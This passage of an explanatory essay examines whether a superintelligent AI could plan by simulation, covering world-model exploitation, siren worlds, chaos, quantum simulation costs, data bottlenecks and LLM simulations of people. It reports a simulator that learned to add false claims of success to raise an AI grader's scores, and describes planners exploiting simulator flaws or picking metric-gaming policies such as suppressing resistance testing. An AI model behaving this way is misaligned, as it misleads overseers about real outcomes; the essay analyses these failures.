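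If a model must predict many steps ahead, engineers can train it on its own rollouts instead of on single steps. Singh found that rollout training gave better predictions after 368 steps in all ten recorded episodes, while single-step training gave better predictions one step ahead. A developer who tested only the next step would therefore have chosen the method that was worse at long predictions.

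Engineers also *randomise* simulators, varying the friction, lighting, object weights and other details so that a policy must work under many conditions and can't depend on one simulator's mistakes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, rebuilds it as a simulation and generates thousands of variations. The company reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on several kinds of real robot, and that the simulations can predict which policies will do better.

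Randomising protects against errors in the quantities the engineers vary. If a model of antibiotic resistance has the wrong rate of careless prescribing, trying a range of rates may reveal a plan that works for all of them. But if the model leaves out how bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, every variation will leave it out too. Wide variation can also lead to overly cautious plans, because the AI must prepare for conditions that don't exist.

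*Adversarial model learning* trains a simulator by searching for policies that exploit its errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, set up a game with two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. This improves the simulator where its errors affect decisions and lets it ignore irrelevant detail, such as static on a background television. They prove that the first player's search is an ordinary learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most, and policies trained in the simulator came close to the best possible real performance.

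However, the first player needs data on how its policies would turn out in the real world. In the experiments, it could collect new data wherever an error seemed likely. For the antibiotic, the most informative policy might be the one most likely to cause resistance, and nobody should try that policy to improve a simulator. The method also protects only against errors that the search finds. An AI that later searched more thoroughly, or considered kinds of plan that the first player never tried, could still find other errors.

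Fresh real data is the most direct remedy, but it must cover the situations that the AI's plans lead to. The delivery robot's data did not do this while the robot avoided the courtyard. New data can also make a simulator worse for training while improving its accuracy on the usual tests, as Singh's 18 copies show, so engineers should retest every updated simulator as if it were new.

The best quick check in the audit was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and see whether it still walked. Ranking the 19 simulators (the original and its 18 copies) by how well this policy followed its commands gave a correlation of about 0.8 with how well new policies walked. Singh warns that the check may only measure how much each copy differed from the original. It also requires a trusted policy. An AI could test its model of antibiotic use against drugs that doctors have used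 for decades, but it would learn little from this about a drug that works in a new way.

Finally, designers can restrict the search. Hafner and colleagues kept Dreamer 4's policy close to its imitation of human players while it practised, so it was less likely to drift into situations absent from the model's training data. But such an agent can't depart far from what people already do, and people would presumably want a superintelligence partly for plans nobody had thought of.

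### Siren worlds

Even a perfect simulator can mislead if the AI or its overseers judge the results badly. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined people inspecting detailed simulations of possible futures and choosing the one they liked best. A *siren world* is a future designed to attract them while hiding something terrible.

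Simulated futures can deceive their inspectors without anyone intending it. The inspectors can check only some features of each future, so a search for the most appealing one will favour futures in which resources go into those features. Armstrong called these *marketing worlds*. Suppose an AI judges its simulated antibiotic policies by the number of resistant infections that hospitals report. A policy that discouraged hospitals from testing for resistance would score very well. Even if the simulation were right about every report and every patient, the AI would still pick a bad policy.

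A small version of this happened while the Qwen Team was training its simulator. Another language model graded the simulator's predictions, and the simulator learned to add claims that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct. These claims raised its grades without making it more accurate. The team then checked some answers with fixed rules and required exact matches where only one answer was right.

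Armstrong suggested searching less. People could set a reasonable standard and accept the first future that meets it, instead of looking for the most attractive one. This helps only if most futures that meet the standard really are good rather than deceptive, which is hard to determine by inspecting the same features again.

The problem is less severe for an AI that judges its own simulations, because it can inspect anything in them. But it must still reduce a whole simulated future to a score. If it learned to score from examples, it may score unusual futures wrongly, and more accurate physics in the simulator wouldn't correct those errors.

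### Would better models keep up with a stronger search?

A superintelligence would presumably have better models than today's systems, so there would be fewer errors to exploit. But it would also be better at finding plans, including those that score well only because of an error. Which effect is larger depends on what kind of errors remain.

If a simulator's errors are moderate and spread evenly over all plans, searching through more plans makes the AI more overconfident but still leads to better choices. Suppose the plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulation adds a random error of the same typical size to each. If the AI simulates 10 plans and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by 1.09 on average, and the plan's true value will also average 1.09. If it simulates a million plans, both averages rise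 to 3.44.

In this case, a more accurate model easily offsets the effect of searching more plans. If the AI halves the typical error, the top-rated plan out of a million is overrated by only 1.09, the same as the top-rated plan out of 10 with the original error. Its average true value rises to 4.35. An AI that knows the size of its errors can also correct for the overconfidence by lowering its estimate of the top-rated plan.

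The outcome changes if the model is nearly always right but has a few gross flaws. Suppose that one plan in a million would be disastrous but gets an enormous score in the simulation. An AI that tries 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. An AI that tries 10 million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it has the highest score. A better model might make these flaws a thousand times rarer, reducing the second AI's chance of finding one to 1%, but if that AI also searched a thousand times as many plans, it would again be almost certain to find one. A real planner would probably find the flaw sooner, because it keeps moving towards higher scores instead of trying plans at random.

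Singh's walking policies look more like this second case. The simulators were accurate on ordinary walking, but training led the policies away from it. A defender of simulation can reply that these were small networks with 200 seconds of data, and that a superintelligence would notice when a plan looked too good. It could use its stronger search to look for flaws in its own model, as Dann and colleagues propose, or check whether a plan still works under several different theories. It could also ask why a plan scores so well, and reject it if the explanation depended on something it had never observed.

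These abilities would help with flaws that show up as contradictions or as disagreement between theories. To discover a mechanism that is missing from all its theories, the AI would still need real observations, however long they take. Longer plans also require much more accuracy. By the square-root rule, to plan ten times as far with the same tolerance, an AI must reduce its error per step a hundredfold.

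A superintelligence could avoid much of the danger by choosing a handful of plans on grounds that don't depend on its simulator, such as a doctor's usual reasons for restricting an antibiotic, and using the simulator only to compare them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them if the optimiser can exploit it. With so few plans to compare, the AI would be unlikely to come across a rare flaw in the simulator, but it would also miss the unusual plans that only a large search can find, including any that really are better.

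Better models will therefore probably outpace stronger search where the AI gets frequent feedback and its plans resemble past events, because it can then find and correct gross flaws. For a long, irreversible and unprecedented plan, neither the theory nor the experiments give a reason to expect this, and a high score in the simulation may indicate an undiscovered error as much as a good plan.

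## How far simulation can replace physical experiments

An AI with an unprecedented plan may need facts that nobody has yet, and the experiments to find them take time. Bacteria need hours to grow and a clinical trial can take years, however fast the AI thinks. Some people expect a superintelligence to skip most of this waiting, because physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter and a better mind could learn much more from existing data. Others reply that building an accurate simulator takes many experiments.

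### How much an observation can reveal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the optimistic case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the stars begin to flicker, and scientists find that the flickering encodes pictures from another universe, one every ten years. The people are much cleverer than real people and work out much of the other universe's physics from the first three pictures. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in his data. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

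Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from data. One bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Twenty bits could therefore at best pick out one possibility in about a million. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, so he thought the limit lay far above anything people achieve. But bits that repeat earlier ones, or have nothing to do with the question being studied, don't help answer it.

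Even in the story, careful thought gives the scientists good candidate theories, but they have to wait for new observations to choose between them. After the first picture, they have two leading theories and can't work out which is right, even after years of trying. The second picture refutes one of them within its first 128 bits, and the third forces a major change to the other.

### What a falling apple leaves out

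A computational physicist replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Under Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. On video, the apples would fall side by side without approaching each other, which suggests that masses don't attract. To arrive at Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose something about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple lies out of view. But it could also explain the same frames by supposing the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

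Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The physicist argues that scientists have to isolate the effect they are looking for, and that ordinary footage rarely does this by accident. The reply also shows pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both came from graphics programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

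In the comments, defenders of Yudkowsky pointed out that he had said only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would be sure of it. They added that Einstein's equations may be about as simple as Newton's to a mind good at mathematics, so the AI could list both. This defence is fair, but an AI that wants to simulate a plan needs to know which theory to use. In the LessWrong discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, Yudkowsky also agreed with a critic that a program which had found physical laws in limited data did not support his claim, because its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant.

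A real superintelligence would have much more than three pictures to start from, because it could read almost everything that scientists have published. The physicist expects that an AI with people's experimental results would have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. The dispute that matters for planning is therefore about how much an AI could work out from existing results, and how many new ones it would need.

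### Fewer and faster tests

If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the AI would need few physical experiments. Old observations sometimes already contain the answer. Before astronomers tested general relativity in 1919 by photographing stars near the eclipsed sun, the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. According to the supplement, scientists insist on new observations mainly because people tend to fit their theories to results they already know, and a better reasoner could have accepted the theory without the eclipse. But astronomers needed generations of precise observations to find the oddity, which amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century.

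If existing data aren't enough, the AI can look for a quicker test, run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several questions in one experiment and then separate the results. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 hospitals has a resistant strain, and a laboratory test takes two days. Testing the hospitals one after another could take more than five years. The AI could instead give each hospital a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains samples from every hospital whose first digit is 1, the second from every hospital whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive result means the infected hospital has a 1 in that place, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the ten results together give its number. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once and identify the hospital in two days, if the test can still detect the strain in a mixture of 512 samples.

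Good design reduces 1,024 tests to ten, but not to zero. If the hospitals are equally likely to be infected and the AI has no other evidence, it needs ten yes-or-no results, because each result can at best halve the possibilities.

The website accepts that some waiting would remain. It compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. But the website argues that intelligent people notice what is slowing them down and work on it. The Human Genome Project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and did most of the mapping in its last two years with improved methods. This shows that a bottleneck can shrink a great deal, though the improvements were largely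 in equipment, which the project also had to build and test.

### The cost of an exact quantum simulation

Quantum mechanics determines how a drug molecule binds to an enzyme. Physicists have known its basic laws for about a century, but calculating what they imply can be extremely hard.

Consider particles with two possible states, such as electrons whose spin can point up or down. In quantum mechanics, a group of them can be in a combination of all possible arrangements at once, and an exact description needs a number for each arrangement, called its *amplitude*. Two particles have four arrangements, three have eight, and n particles have 2^n. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory required grows as follows:

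| Particles | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^15 times as much as for 50 |

*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes how to simulate 50 qubits, or two-state quantum systems, on JUPITER, a machine with about 24,000 of the most powerful chips then available. Each further qubit doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a million times as much memory could add only about 20. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) describes storing each amplitude of the quantum state less precisely, in 8 bytes instead of 16, but this makes room for only one more qubit.

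These figures are for a method that can handle any state. Real molecules are often much simpler, and chemists have found ways to take advantage of that. One example is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The usual model needs 152 two-state units, far too many to describe exactly, and researchers had made it a standard example of a problem for future quantum computers.

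In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the precision chemists usually want. The cluster has many competing low-energy states, but each is fairly simple, so the team started from 78,750 rough guesses, kept 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to fewer and fewer of them. Two different methods gave answers about 0.6 kilocalories per mole apart. The team estimated that the longest part of the calculation would take 46 seconds in an ideal run on the Frontier supercomputer, whereas a recent study put the time on a quantum computer at 8.6 hours.

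The result shows that calculations on 152 particles can be within reach, but this one relied on some extrapolation. The best energy calculated directly by one of the methods was almost 9 kilocalories above the final estimate. The model also leaves out many of the cluster's electrons and the movements of the surrounding protein. When Zhai and colleagues included more of these, they had to use rougher methods, which could not determine which of several states was lowest in energy. An earlier experiment with labelled iron atoms had ruled out one family of candidates, and the calculation started from a structure that other scientists had measured with X-rays.

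A quantum computer could represent n two-state particles with n *qubits*, its basic units of memory. That would remove the memory problem, but it wouldn't solve every problem in chemistry. The 8.6-hour estimate covers one energy in the simplified model and assumes that the computer starts from a state resembling the answer. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) warns that quantum computers may take longer than expected to become useful for realistic versions of the cluster, which are much larger.

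A superintelligence would probably find better approximations than people have. It could also prefer designs that are easy to analyse, as with software, but a drug must still work with whatever enzymes the patient's liver contains.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely makes the initial error about ten doublings smaller (2^10 = 1,024), so the forecast stays useful for only about 20 days longer. In general:

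extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

To gain 60 days, forecasters would have to measure a billion times more precisely.

The limit may be stricter if small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose the first halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, the second by one day, and each later halving by half as much as the one before. The halvings can then never add more than four days in total, however precise the measurements become. Meteorologists have long believed that something like this happens in the atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow quickly and spread to larger ones. The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast the weather of a particular day more than about two weeks ahead.

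Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that estimate with GraphCast, the AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they looked for small changes to the recorded starting state that would make GraphCast's forecast match the weather that followed. The changes reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of these cases, they fitted 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts were practically useful for 27.5 days and had some measurable skill for 33.

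No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right changes to the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist, but even that is uncertain for the real atmosphere. They used a version of GraphCast with a grid too coarse to represent individual storms, so it may leave out the rapid error growth that the two-week estimate depends on. When they gave the adjusted starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

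In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself, rather than the starting state, to fit the later weather. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had, so a good fit to the past doesn't show whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the measurements. An AI with several independent models could check its own simulations the same way, as long as it also had records of what really happened.

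Chaos limits forecasts of particular events more than it limits plans. An AI needn't predict which patient will first carry a resistant strain if it can monitor for such strains and respond, but a long simulation can't replace that monitoring.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) responds to critics who infer from such limits that further gains in intelligence would soon be of little use. If each extra step into the future requires exponentially more data and computing power, even a vast advantage in intelligence may allow only slightly longer forecasts. Sotala replies that people may be nowhere near the limits. In a forecasting tournament about world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, although most had no special expertise in the topics. Sotala adds that people's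 mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables.

The tournament shows that careful reasoning can greatly improve on ordinary forecasts. It doesn't show how far an AI could surpass the best human forecasters, because nobody knows how much of their remaining error better reasoning would remove. Sotala also cites research finding that weather forecasters and chess masters become reliable, while stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't. The reliable experts improve because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A superintelligence might learn more from each result, but it would still have little to learn from when results are rare or slow to arrive.

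### Facts that no computation supplies

No amount of thought can recover a fact that has left no trace in the data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who has three siblings, the first male and the second female. Without further evidence, even a perfect reasoner can't tell the sex of the third.

A simulation also depends on facts about particular cells and machines. Two bacteria with identical genes may contain different amounts of a protein that pumps an antibiotic out of the cell, and a valve in the factory that makes the drug may have a crack. The AI can use the laws of physics to work out what would follow in each case, but somebody has to check which case is real. Checking may take only seconds with a camera or a sensor.

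The essay mainly argues that data may contain an answer that takes too long to extract. A map of 200 cities contains everything needed to find the shortest route through all of them, but there are about 2 × 10^372 possible routes, and no computer could check them one by one. However, a hard problem can have easier cases, and better methods can avoid most of the work. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points by ruling out huge groups of routes at once.

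The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how many steps it takes to discover something like gravity, so the comparison doesn't give a definite limit for a superintelligence. More usefully, it argues that intelligent systems save time by reusing earlier results, much as children memorise the multiplication table instead of adding repeatedly. An AI that already knows chemistry can learn a lot from one new measurement, but that knowledge came from a great deal of earlier data.

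### Proteins, antibiotics and automated laboratories

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that simulation can't replace data collection because "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

Protein structure prediction is a good test of this claim. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape helps determine which drugs will bind to it. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments do, without simulating how the chain folds. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories measured over five decades.

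Lee is right that AlphaFold could not have worked without those experiments. But DeepMind has since used it to predict more than 200 million structures, over a thousand for each one in its training data. So experiments can be essential for building a predictor but unnecessary for most of its later predictions. This works because new proteins tend to resemble known ones. AlphaFold is less reliable for unusual proteins, and a structure alone doesn't show what a drug will do in a patient.

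Drug discovery shows how much testing remains after a good prediction. In 2025, a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to generate more than 36 million candidate compounds for new antibiotics. The team screened them with AI models trained on laboratory tests of thousands of compounds on bacteria. It then made 24 of the candidates, and seven were active against their target bacteria. Two of these also reduced infections in mice. Seven out of 24 is an excellent rate for untested molecules, but the team had to make all 24 to find out which ones worked. It could not learn from the models or the mice how quickly resistance would spread among human patients.

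Automated laboratories speed up physical experiments but don't replace them. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tried more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%. The AI got this result by running far more experiments than a person could have by hand, and by using the results of each round to choose the next.

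Automation can also pass a simulation's errors on to the experiment. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made, in 17 days, 41 of 58 new materials that calculations had predicted would be stable. Other chemists re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In many cases, the calculations had assumed that different atoms sit in a regular pattern, but in the real material they were probably mixed at random, as in known compounds. The laboratory's software had used the predicted patterns to interpret its measurements. An AI that designs, runs and interprets its own experiments would need some way to detect that the whole set of predictions was wrong.

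Lee had argued in an earlier article, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, that inventions generally require a lot of trial and error. For example, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament. When Lee put this to Bostrom in an interview, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose, from a huge range of possible designs, one that would work despite the uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This is plausible if the AI has enough reliable parts to choose from. But Lego bricks fit because their maker has already measured and tested them, and a wholly new technology might not have such parts.

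### Will a lack of data hold back a superintelligence?

The same disagreement arises over how quickly AI could become superintelligent at most kinds of work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects a shortage of good data to slow AI systems' rapid improvement of AI software inside data centres, but probably by less than a factor of two. Today's systems need far more examples than people do, but automated researchers could look for a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. The article argues that such a method would probably carry over from software to the physical world, even though trained systems often don't. For example, the AlphaZero learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a program that has only learned chess can't play Go.

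The AI would then need examples of real work. According to Forethought, if 1,000 people in a profession recorded everything they did for four months, the AI could learn from over 300 years of experience. Forethought acknowledges that companies may refuse to share their data, but expects competition to make it hard for them to keep refusing. It predicts that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the rapid improvement in software.

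Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees, arguing that AI systems lack the data to learn most tasks and couldn't make up for it with simulated practice. Programming has been unusually easy for AI to learn because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other tasks it has only descriptions and advice, which Reed compares to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Even an AI that learns efficiently needs data to learn from. Simulated practice wouldn't provide it, because AI systems would have no reliable way to score their attempts. In one test of programming ability, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted. An AI that improved itself against such tests might only appear to be approaching superintelligence. Reed therefore expects that reaching superintelligence would require slow and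 expensive use of AI throughout the real economy.

Both sides accept that an AI needs real data to do real work, so much depends on whether the data already exist or could soon exist. An AI would probably learn what doctors do from Forethought's recordings within months, and it would also learn a lot about existing antibiotics. But 300 years of recorded prescribing would contain no case of resistance to a drug that nobody had yet taken, so Reed's objection is much stronger for new drugs.

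Reed's conclusion may still overstate how much real-world use the AI would need. The AI could expose bacteria to the new drug in thousands of laboratory cultures at once and learn within weeks which mutations make them resistant. It could then combine those results with what it knows about how earlier resistant strains spread, and choose a few hospitals where a trial would reveal the most. This might replace years of broad, unplanned experience with a much smaller set of experiments. The trial would still take as long as patients take to recover and bacteria take to spread.

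## How well people and societies can be simulated

An AI that could simulate doctors and farmers accurately would have much less need for slow trials of how they use a new antibiotic. Researchers have tested how well language models simulate real people, and how good the results look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

### A thousand interviewed people

At first, simulated people were judged only on whether they were believable. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a small virtual town where a language model ran all 25 inhabitants, who planned their days and remembered their conversations. In the evaluation, 100 people compared how believably different versions of the system answered interview questions, but a believable character may not behave like any real person.

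*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) compared simulated people with the real ones. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, without the answer they wanted to predict, and told the model to respond as the person would.

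Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again. People don't always repeat their own answers, so this retest is a sensible standard for a simulation. The latest version of the study, which uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for the General Social Survey:

| Method of predicting a person's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
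| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations was 92% as accurate as the retest, but giving everyone the most common answer was already 75% as accurate. The gap in raw accuracy between the most common answer and the retest was 20.2 percentage points. Demographic details, such as age, race and political views, closed only about one point of that gap, while interview and survey answers together closed 13.5 points, or two thirds.

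The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic details alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players stuck too closely to the choices that would earn them the most. For predicting farmers, this failure may matter more than the success on the survey, because buying antibiotics also involves money.

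In the five experiments, the same simulations put the effects in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to establish this firmly. They overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations based on demographic details. An AI using such simulations might correctly choose the better of two campaigns against careless prescribing but expect it to work several times as well as it actually would.

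### Digital twins and new questions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a model of one person built from that person's earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They invited the people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

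Each twin, a simulation of a particular person, was scored by how close its answers were to that person's real ones. If the twin answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answered 5, the score was 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulations that used only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that chance could explain. A model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The twins were better than the demographic simulations at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the average correlation was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15. In estimating the whole group's average answer, the twins were about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

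Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well while capturing little about individuals. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a ban on farm antibiotics at 60 out of 100 on average and one farmer rates it at 35, his deviation is −25. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will often be close, even though it can't tell this farmer from any other. In four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language models by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, which an AI asking something new wouldn't have.

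No model could predict the deviations if they were just noise. To check, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, but the model's predictions accounted for only 5.3%. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Newer models and further training on human answers left most of it unexplained.

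These findings seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations closed two thirds of the gap. The most likely explanation is that Park's interviews were more relevant to the survey questions. They contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. Ahn and colleagues also found that their model recovered far more of the question-specific part on policy questions than on others. An AI predicting how a farmer will use a new antibiotic would therefore probably learn more from asking him a few questions about sick cattle than from his life story.

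Twins could still be useful if they reduced the number of real people researchers have to survey. In the standard method, researchers survey a small group, use the answers to correct the twins' average error, and then add twins of people they haven't surveyed. The twins make the result more precise only if they show who is above and below the average. With unlimited twins and a correlation of r between twin and person, the method can reduce the number of people needed by at most r². At r = 0.2, that is 4%, so a study that needs 1,000 people would still need 960. To halve the number, r would have to be about 0.71. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differ from them, and that newer models and richer information did not reliably reduce the number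 of people needed.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop and correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, on the kinds of opinion survey it was trained on. About 6% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Group predictions this accurate may be enough for an AI deciding on a national policy, if people's answers are a good guide to what they will do.

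### Predicting the next choice and running a whole experiment

Psychologists have far more detailed records of choices than of opinions. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and described each experiment in words. They then fine-tuned a language model on the choices and called the result Centaur.

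Centaur was tested on people left out of its training data. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the same language model before fine-tuning. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported scores.) It also did better than the untuned model on experiments with new stories, new rules and new subjects, such as logical reasoning.

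However, Centaur made these predictions one choice at a time, and it was given the person's real earlier choices. To simulate somebody, a model must continue from its own earlier choices, as in a rollout. Binz and colleagues tried this in three kinds of experiment and reported humanlike results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found serious failures in other tests.

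One of their tasks shows why the two abilities differ. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. People change machines after several losses. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" would predict nearly every choice correctly, because people seldom switch. But if that model plays by itself, it stays with the losing machine forever. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than the untuned model, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. In another task, which Binz and colleagues had also used, people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Similarly, a ten-year simulation of prescribing would need simulated doctors who change their habits when a drug stops working, but a model can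 predict next month's prescriptions very well without simulating such changes.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions became worse but were still better than the specialised models' in all four tasks. If Centaur had followed the order, it would have chosen J every time and predicted people badly. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. That would be a serious weakness in a planning tool, because a new plan often amounts to new instructions.

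Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur moves towards a model of behaviour without cognition, instead of a theory of the mind. Such a model might still be good enough for planning if it got the behaviour right. There is also some evidence that Centaur's simulated participants are useful despite their faults. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that AI agents developed theories of human choice by experimenting on Centaur, and that such theories can carry over to real people. The researchers checked the theories against ten human experiments, and an AI would have to check its own theories in the same way.

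### Adding beliefs and intentions

If someone moves a woman's mug into a cabinet while she looks away, she will look for it where she left it. A model that tracks only the mug would wrongly predict that she will look in the cabinet. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, therefore distinguishes physical world models from *mental world models*, which represent people's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions.

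In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) used existing language models to build a system that predicts what a person will do next. The system first lists the physical facts of a scene and what each person believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the person whose action it is predicting can see and know, simulates how each possible action would change the objects and everyone's state of mind, and picks the action that fits best. They tested it on 448 short scenes, where it had to choose a character's most likely next action from six options.

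The system scored an average of 87.9 out of 100 across eight language models. The same models averaged 63.3 when they answered directly and 74.6 when they reasoned in words first, while people scored 98.5. The system's score fell to 75.8 without the beliefs and feelings and to 71.4 without the physical facts. When Fei and Zhao replaced parts of the system's work with correct answers, the largest improvement came from correcting its predictions of how an action would change the situation. Errors of that kind can add up over a long rollout.

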